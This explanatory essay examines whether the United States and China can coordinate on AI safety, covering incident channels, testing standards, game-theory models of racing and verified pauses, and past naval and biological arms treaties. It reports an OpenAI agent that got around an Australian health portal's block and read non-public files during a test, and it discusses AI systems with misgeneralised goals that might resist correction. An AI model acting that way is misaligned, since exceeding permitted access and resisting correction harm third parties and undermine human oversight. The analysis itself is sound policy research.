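# Can the United States and China coordinate on AI safety while competing?

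## What coordination would mean and what is in dispute

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats a lead in AI as a matter of national power. They have also begun to talk about the dangers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication line for AI incidents. But the rivalry continued. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the two leaders' next meeting, in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

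Coordination means any arrangement, from a telephone line to a treaty, by which two states adjust what they do about AI risk in response to each other. American officials in 2026 often say "SI", for "super intelligence", where everyone else says "AI". The Trump administration prefers this term, which does not imply a system beyond human ability, although researchers who write "superintelligence" usually do mean that.

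### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Developers train such a model by running very large amounts of data through a neural network on specialised chips. Compute means the chips and processing power, and researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from some 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

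Misuse, the simpler of the two dangers here, is when someone uses a model that works as intended to do harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

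Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say it would require a system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The tendency can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal its designers did not intend. A far more capable system with a wrongly learned goal might resist correction. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch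 the problem. Bengio and colleagues judged, based on evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control.

In June 2026 an agent caused trouble abroad on a much smaller scale during an internal test by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Its task was to research public spending on medicines. When an Australian government health portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction, read non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The Australian government believes that no personal data leaked. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told Australia by emailing a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* quotes a company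 statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". Nobody had asked for the intrusion, and it happened on another country's computers, though it was not a loss of control in the severe sense.

Harm from frontier AI crosses borders because computer networks are international, pathogens spread as people travel, and the models themselves spread. Once a developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can pass on capabilities cheaply even when the original model stays private. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that the safety of AI systems is an American concern wherever their developers are.

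Another danger, that an accident will be mistaken for an attack, exists only between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He argues that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

### Forms of coordination, from weakest to strongest

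The least demanding form of coordination is exchanging information. In a November 2026 speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the example of the two governments sharing methods for testing advanced models. Even this is risky, because much of the material is dual-use research, which improves safety but can also improve capability or cause harm. For example, working out how to test whether a model can design a pathogen may come close to working out how to make it do so. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risks and benefits of cooperating depend on the area of research. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rule of thumb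 that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also coined the name for the next form, safety in parallel. Each country reduces AI risk in its own interest, whatever the other does, and the two keep exchanging information without a binding deal. For example, American and Chinese regulators might each test new models for the ability to evade a human operator, because each fears the consequences at home, and their officials might then explain to one another how the tests work. Less sensitive matters could go through Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts who have no authority to commit their governments. Sheehan is firm that safety must not be bargained over, with China promising more of it in return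 for looser American controls on chips. He thinks a half-hearted concession would not produce the sustained effort that the problem requires.

An incident channel is a direct line by which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. Trump and Xi agreed on such a line in September 2026. Using it is harder for a government than taking part in a seminar on testing, because the government must quickly admit something embarrassing to a rival. An 84-day delay like the one in the Australian case would defeat the purpose. Whether the line works also depends on its details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks which officials would staff it and what would count as an incident, since the theft of a model, a break-in carried out with AI and a market crash could all qualify.

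Shared testing standards would commit the two countries to a common method and, in their strongest form, to accepting each other's results. For example, a Chinese regulator could approve an American model based on a test done in the United States to an agreed standard. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that both countries already have something to build on. The US standards agency NIST has worked on evaluation, and China's internet regulator assesses chatbots before it licenses them. Much of the science for such standards is unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the areas that still need research.

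The strongest form of coordination is verified limits on development, where each party can check that the other is keeping the agreement. The two states might, for instance, cap the FLOP that any developer may use in one training run and let each other inspect the data centres. Such a cap could serve pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing, and other proposals go as far as a worldwide moratorium. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

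The ranking is rough. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement limits how AI is used but not how it is developed, and Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance in his public account of it.

### Two questions that people run together

Whether the two governments will coordinate is a separate question from whether Western researchers, advocates and governments can affect that. A frightening accident might push Washington and Beijing into an agreement that advocates did nothing to bring about. A laboratory in China might also adopt a safety technique that Californian researchers published, even if the governments had no agreement. Chan's forecast about a treaty concerns only the most demanding version of the first question.

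The second question also depends on who is asking. The US government is one of the two parties, so for American officials influence means influence over Beijing. An advocate in Washington has to influence the American government first, and a British or Australian official has to influence two foreign governments. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within each country rather than between them. If he is right, someone who can influence one government may achieve more than someone who works on the relationship between the two.

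### The case that influence is negligible

The sceptical argument has four premises.

1. States decide how AI development goes, and they decide by self-interest.
2. Both governments see a lead in AI as vital.
3. Neither can check whether the other is holding back.
4. Foreign safety ideas carry little weight in Beijing.

On this view, a Western campaign for restraint can therefore restrain only the West. China would not copy the restraint, could not be trusted to match it, and would gain ground while it lasted. This implies that advocates have some power at home, since otherwise they would slow nobody, but that they have no useful effect on the joint outcome.

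Few people would deny that states make the final decision, but they disagree about how much outsiders can influence it. The relevant evidence is cases in which one can trace an idea from a researcher or a campaign to a law, a company's practice or an official statement. The record of official talks also helps, because it shows what the governments put on the agenda and what they left off.

State documents and policies are evidence of how much each country values a lead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Werbach reads Trump as describing a race with a finish line and Xi as describing a contest without one, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. But even without such a race,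 a lead could be vital to Beijing for its economy and army. Werbach adds that the dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as cyberattacks, often have military or intelligence value, which neither side is likely to give up.

Verification research addresses whether restraint can be checked. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build dangerous systems on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with little to look for.

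Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had become a higher priority for the Chinese government but remained tied to geopolitical competition. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review said the difficulty is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. Officials who believe it is will discount the message however good the science is. Chinese policy documents can show whether safety concerns are present, but finding where those concerns came from is harder and takes the same kind of tracing as measuring the influence of domestic advocacy.

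### The case that coordination is possible

The opposing argument has five premises.

1. Both sides lose from a loss of control.
2. Few actors matter.
3. Rivals have made agreements before.
4. Limited cooperation needs no trust.
5. Safety knowledge spreads.

If these hold, the weaker forms of coordination are achievable, and people who produce safety knowledge can affect what developers in both countries do, even without a treaty.

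The main argument for coordination is that both countries could suffer the same loss. An AI system beyond anyone's control would not obey the country that built it any more than it would obey the other, so the usual reasons for trying to win would not apply. Xi appears to accept at least the general point. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that he told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Researchers can use formal models to work out what two rivals should do if each stands to lose in this way, but not to estimate how likely the loss is. Those estimates come only from structured expert judgement, and the experts are divided.

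The claim that there are few actors rests largely on cost, and it applies only to frontier systems. If a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, most countries cannot afford to build one. Singer (2026) argues that a global conversation on AI needs the United States and China to lay its foundation. But Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, so the claim depends heavily on whether the cost of entry stays high. Evidence on compute, and on how fast open-weight models and distillation close the gap, would do more than diplomacy to settle that question.

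Rivals have reached agreements before. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) cites American and Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety, and the question is how far that comparison applies to AI.

The claim that cooperation does not require trust is mainly Sheehan's. American officials do not have to believe a Chinese counterpart who says that Beijing takes some risk "very seriously". Over a few days of detailed conversation, they can judge whether the other side has thought about the risk and worked to guard against it. He calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. The record of official talks can show whether real meetings produce such confidence, and surveys of experts can show which topics are safe enough to try.

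Only the last of the five premises is directly about influence. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint research raises the chance that whoever first deploys a superintelligent system will know how to make it pursue the intended goals. The knowledge could travel in both directions, since Sheehan expects that some future advances in testing may come from China. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in Jewish World Review. A count of papers cannot show whether Western work prompted them or whether any developer changed a model because of them.

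A reader could accept most of the points on both lists. The difficulty of checking restraint is an objection to verified limits, but hardly one to an incident channel, which requires no inspection. A lead in AI could be vital even if losing control of AI would be ruinous, and the outcome would then depend on how likely each government thinks a loss of control is. The two arguments conflict most directly over which foreign ideas reach Beijing, but even there they may be about different things. A Chinese laboratory can adopt a Western method of testing models while its government ignores every Western appeal to slow down.

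## What formal models say about racing and restraint

If a government fears losing control of AI, whether it should hold back depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Researchers usually study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller gives each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a state values it, and works out what a state seeking the highest payoff would do. Nobody has measured these payoffs for advanced AI.

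### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose that two states can each race to build a far more powerful AI system or hold back. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Winning is worth 100 to a state, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each, and defeat is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. A state that races alone is sure to win, but if it runs a 20% risk of catastrophe on the way, its expected payoff is 80. If both race, each can expect only 30, since either may lose and haste makes a catastrophe more likely. (An even chance of winning combined with a 40% risk of catastrophe would give that figure.)

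| Payoff to one state (illustrative) | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 60 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone racer's risk is 20% | 80 | 30 |
| Race, if a lone racer's risk is 50% | 50 | 20 |

When the lone racer's risk is 20%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 80 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 30 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 30 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

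If the technology is more dangerous, so that the lone racer's risk is 50%, racing alone is worth only 50, and in this example mutual racing falls to 20. Each state now does best by matching the other's choice, since restraint is worth 60 rather than 50 if the other holds back, and racing is worth 20 rather than 0 if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though each is free to run off after a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

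In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint has an expected payoff of 60p, because it yields 60 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing otherwise. Racing has an expected payoff of 50p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 30p. Restraint is better when 60p > 20 + 30p, which means p must be above 2/3. Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same threshold. A state that shows restraint while its rival races gets 20 less than it would have by racing, and a state that races while its rival shows restraint gets 10 less than it would have by showing restraint. Because the first loss is twice as large, a state should choose restraint only if the odds that its rival will do the same are better than two to one.

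The example suggests that persuasion could change a government's best choice only if it convinces the government that a lone racer's risk is above 40%, the point beyond which racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Raising the government's estimate from 10% to 30% would leave it in a prisoner's dilemma, with racing still its best choice. At 50%, restraint would make sense if the government thought its rival was at least 67% likely to show restraint too. At 70%, with mutual racing still worth 20, that threshold drops to 40%.

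The stag hunt also appears in more elaborate models. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies instead of states. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies cannot properly observe whether the others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of countries to argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

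### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as supporters of racing do, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. Under these assumptions, a state has to overcome three dangers before it can benefit from winning the race.

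The first risk is war. An American project that threatened to cancel out China's nuclear deterrent would give China a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to notice the project, did not grasp its importance or expected to win the race itself. The second risk is loss of control, which would hurt the winner as much as the loser. A system would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved too fast for others to keep up, and that is also when the risk of losing control would be highest. The third risk is that the few people in command of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

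Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The threshold is low because they value racing alone at only a fifth of mutual restraint, which a supporter of racing would dispute.

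*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs assumed by supporters of racing and revises them in stages. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) The initial payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0. The paper then lowers the value of mutual racing to 1, partly because a race weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind.

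Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination. A state may need to be many steps ahead of its rival, not one, and a rival that is falling behind can steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense. Racing and restraint now both score 3 against a rival that holds back, but racing still beats restraint by 1 to 0 against a rival that races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would still do better to race. The game becomes a true stag hunt only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. They offer reasons to think it is, since human extinction may be much worse than foreign domination and severe sanctions could punish a lone racer. They also think that a threat to sabotage any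 project that gets too far ahead might slow a race for a time, but could lead to nuclear escalation.

The most serious objection is that, even if all these dangers are real, the rival may race anyway, and then most of the risk exists whatever a state does. Joining the race would add a little to the risk of catastrophe and greatly reduce the risk of domination. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it does not build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards the result as equally bad whether China loses control or dominates. A state that cares only about its survival will prefer the 10% risk. The example leaves out the danger of war, but it shows that an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building a superintelligence below 10%.

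Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the objection that a rival may be certain to race by arguing that no rival is. They add that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so believing in a race can cause one. They take no position on what to do if a rival were certain to race. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel forced to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. But this argument works only if each side's decision responds to the other's. If Beijing decides whether to race for reasons unrelated to American restraint, the objection stands, and no model can settle whether Beijing decides this way.

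Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control is a reason for the United States to race, because a comfortable lead would let it spend some of the time gained on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not attack in the meantime, and that the United States could then push China into a safety regime or defeat it with acceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

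### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. If it fails, a disaster strikes both states. Each state values its own successful use of the technology at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's successful use somewhere in between. The greater the enmity between the two states, the lower that last value is.

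The incentive to cut corners on safety depends heavily on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance brings victory. Each state has a strong reason to sacrifice safety for a slight advantage when the better performer is almost sure to win, but if luck matters more, cutting corners gains little and both can be careful without much reducing their chances of winning.

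Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. The race is at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when neither knows even that. States that know only their own capability choose more safety if they are strong, because they expect to win anyway, and gamble if they are weak, because they suspect they are behind. When both capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. If the gap is large, the state behind gains little by cutting corners on safety, and the leader has little need to. If the states find they are close, both cut safety sharply.

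In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a capability gap of 0.9 or more removes the risk of disaster. A gap of 0.45 leaves a 50% risk, and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90% risk. Averaged over all possible gaps, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the main simulation, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at about the point where a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

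Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private knowledge with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which set off the space race, illustrates public knowledge between close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the good fit does not test it.

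This matters even for the weakest form of coordination, exchanging information. Two governments that swap test results on their best AI models also reveal how capable those models are. According to the formal model, that helps early on, when progress is uncertain, or when one side is well behind, but it does harm late in a close race. Exchanging only safety methods would avoid some of the problem. A rival's view of the danger also matters. In the formal model, if one state worries less about disaster, the other responds by cutting its own safety too, so a rival that came to fear disaster more would make both states more careful.

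The size of the gap between rivals also matters in related models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leading are high, whether it is depends on the size of the gap.

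### How long a pause could last

Unlike these models, the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) follows an agreement month by month. Gan built it partly to test Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified five-year pause. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch up, because it must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

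If research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The catch-up takes twice as long as the original lead when u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The 12 months are an assumption, because Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project and then calculated how strong diffusion would have to be to match them.

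This gives the leader some room to pause on its own. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29%, which supports part of Aschenbrenner's case. But if the leader alone adopts a ceiling on monthly risk, the chance rises to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader mainly at the end, when systems are most dangerous, so the follower can draw close at a high level of capability. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other's system. If it does not, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the leader's 12-month pause and 99% with a full-speed race.

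A mutual pause can last longer because neither side gains on the other. If both countries keep to it for 36 months while continuing safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2.3%, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. But either country could advance in secret.

Gan defines the response window as the time a country has to discover that its rival is cheating and act on it. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the leader, minus any delay before the leader can restart. Inspections that find the cheating after the follower has overtaken the leader come too late.

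How much monitoring mutual restraint requires depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Gan gives each state a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other waits, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a state caught cheating in time gets only 1, because the other side starts racing again. If q is the chance of detection in time, the expected payoff from cheating is q + 3.2(1 − q), which falls to 2.5, the payoff from mutual restraint, when q is about 32%. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

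Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement (2.5 minus 1). The shorter the window, the more intensively inspectors have to work to reach the 32%. At Gan's assumed price, the necessary monitoring costs more than 1.5 if the window is shorter than 6.89 months. If the window is at least that long, the agreement is supportable, meaning that both countries can have an interest in joining and keeping it.

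Growing compute shortens the window. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, and in the example compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in month 18 begins from the same frozen level of capability as one that started on the first day, but it has eight times the compute, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, falling below the critical 6.89 at month 18.9. Comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal this change, because both stay frozen during the pause.

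| Gan's example | Agreement supportable until |
|---|---|
| Main case | month 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research in both countries | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Follower six months behind with equal compute | never |

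Matched safety research makes keeping the agreement safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and both will pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months. The limit of month 31.8 then comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months, because after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, longer than the 12 they have on the first day.

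Rivals that are nearly equal have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and does not need diffusion can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case, so the agreement cannot begin at the original price of monitoring, though it can at half that price. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and restraint can last only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, but it is never supportable if six months is enough.

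A bigger American lead would not necessarily make agreement easier, because a wide lead gives the leader more time to respond but the follower less reason to sign. Gan's main case assumes that each country would end up with half the control if both raced. If the leader could expect 60%, the follower would gain less from restraint, and the agreement would be supportable only until month 2.9. The model does not combine this effect with that of the leader's extra response time.

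Gan's dates also depend on what counts as losing. In the scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because one country can use it against the other before either reaches the top.

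A high risk of catastrophe is the best reason for a pause, but it can also make a pause harder to enforce, because the threat to restart may be hard to believe. Gan's game assumes milder risks than the 80% in the scenario. Under the scenario's own risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to rejoin the race, and no amount of inspection would deter a follower that knew this. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

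### The security cost of inspection

Gan treats monitoring as a use of resources, but a military planner may worry more about what the inspectors learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) uses this concern to explain why rival states very rarely agree to limit arms, even though they could save money by doing so. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who checks that an army lacks one weapon may find out which others it has, and a state may prefer an arms race to giving that much access. An appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

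An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, applies the argument to AI, saying that access that reassures one side can also reveal the other's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later crisis or war. It adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. That basis may be missing in a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly.

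The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study technologies with both civilian and military uses. Katzke and Futerman summarise them as finding that arms control is most likely to work when inspectors can easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the largest data centres and a state could keep its military systems in other buildings. They also think the stakes are high enough for states to accept that some secrets will leak.

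But companies also use very large data centres to train the models they sell, so size alone would not identify a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites. New technology can also help inspectors. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests asking of any new tool how much a state can observe without the other side's cooperation, whether it can demonstrably control what information it gives away, and how easily it can hide things.

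Gan's results would be less hopeful if they included the value of the secrets that inspections might give away. In the main case, the agreement cannot start if monitoring costs more than about 1.7 times the assumed price. If each inspection also gave away secrets worth three-quarters of its price, the total cost would be 1.75 times the assumed price, and the agreement could not start.

### Limits of the models

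All the payoffs are assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. Gan presents the dates as results for the stated inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effects deserves more confidence than the dates, because compute growth shortens the window in every variation Gan tries that has a window.

These models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of preferences. A real government must deal with companies that may want to race when it does not, and with agencies that disagree about the danger. Gan does not model companies and governments together. In a later book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries. A model with one unchanging decision-maker for each country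 cannot represent this effect. Gan's game also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which might make cooperation easier because a country that cheated would lose the benefits of later rounds.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, as in the stag hunt, even when payoffs are favourable and monitoring is affordable. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will race, because racing is the best response to a rival that cheats. The models can show that an agreement could hold once both sides expect it to, but they take those expectations as given.

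## What earlier agreements between rivals show

People on both sides of the AI debate cite a few historical cases in which rival governments had to build the expectation that the other side would show restraint. In May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* used two failed treaties to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. The institute, an American free-market think tank, warns that useful talks can gradually turn into binding limits, which put a party that honours them at a disadvantage to one that does not.

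### Two treaties that failed

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was meant to stop a battleship race between the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It limited battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers but not the numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Japan could have three tons of capital ships (the largest warships) for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. In return, the Americans and British accepted limits on fortifying Pacific island bases, so an American fleet sent against Japan would have had less support on the way. Japan's navy minister also saw that the deal would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

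The Washington Naval Treaty worked well at first. A history from the U.S. Naval Institute says that the powers scrapped ships exactly as the treaty required and cut their naval budgets. They could do this without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, although Japan did understate the weight of some cruisers. Japan also left openly. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*, and the limits stayed in force for two more years. It declined to give assurances about the size of its new battleships only in 1938, when the limits no longer bound it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*. In R Street's account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and built whatever it liked, while its former partners found that they had spent years planning their navies around limits Japan no longer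 recognised. R Street blames both of the failures it describes on the difficulty of verification and on how little countries lose by defecting, but verification had little to do with this one.

R Street could make a better case from the treaty's effect on the countries that stayed in it. Goldstein and Maurer (1994) write in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* that the treaty system kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. But some of the American weakness was voluntary. In the 1920s, when the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, Congress authorised eight large ones and paid for two. American and British leaders also weren't alarmed when Japan left, because they expected to win any arms race that followed.

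The treaty system broke down largely because of Japanese politics. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to accept a compromise on cruisers over the fierce objections of his naval chief of staff. Six weeks after he won final approval, a gunman shot him, and he later died of his wounds. The treaty's opponents then drove its supporters out of influential positions in the navy. In 1936 rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi, another statesman who had resisted the militarists, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. By then governments also saw warship spending as a way to revive their economies, whereas in 1922 they had seen it as waste.

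The treaty also redirected the competition. The political scientist Hedley Bull, cited in Goldstein and Maurer's foreword, warned Cold War negotiators that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines. A cap on the computation used in one training run could similarly push developers toward methods that the cap did not count.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports R Street's argument much better. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspections. R Street notes that the Soviet Union began a secret programme immediately after signing and built one of the largest in history, and that South Africa and Iraq also cheated. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. An AI laboratory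 breaking a treaty would have the same reason to lie about an accident.

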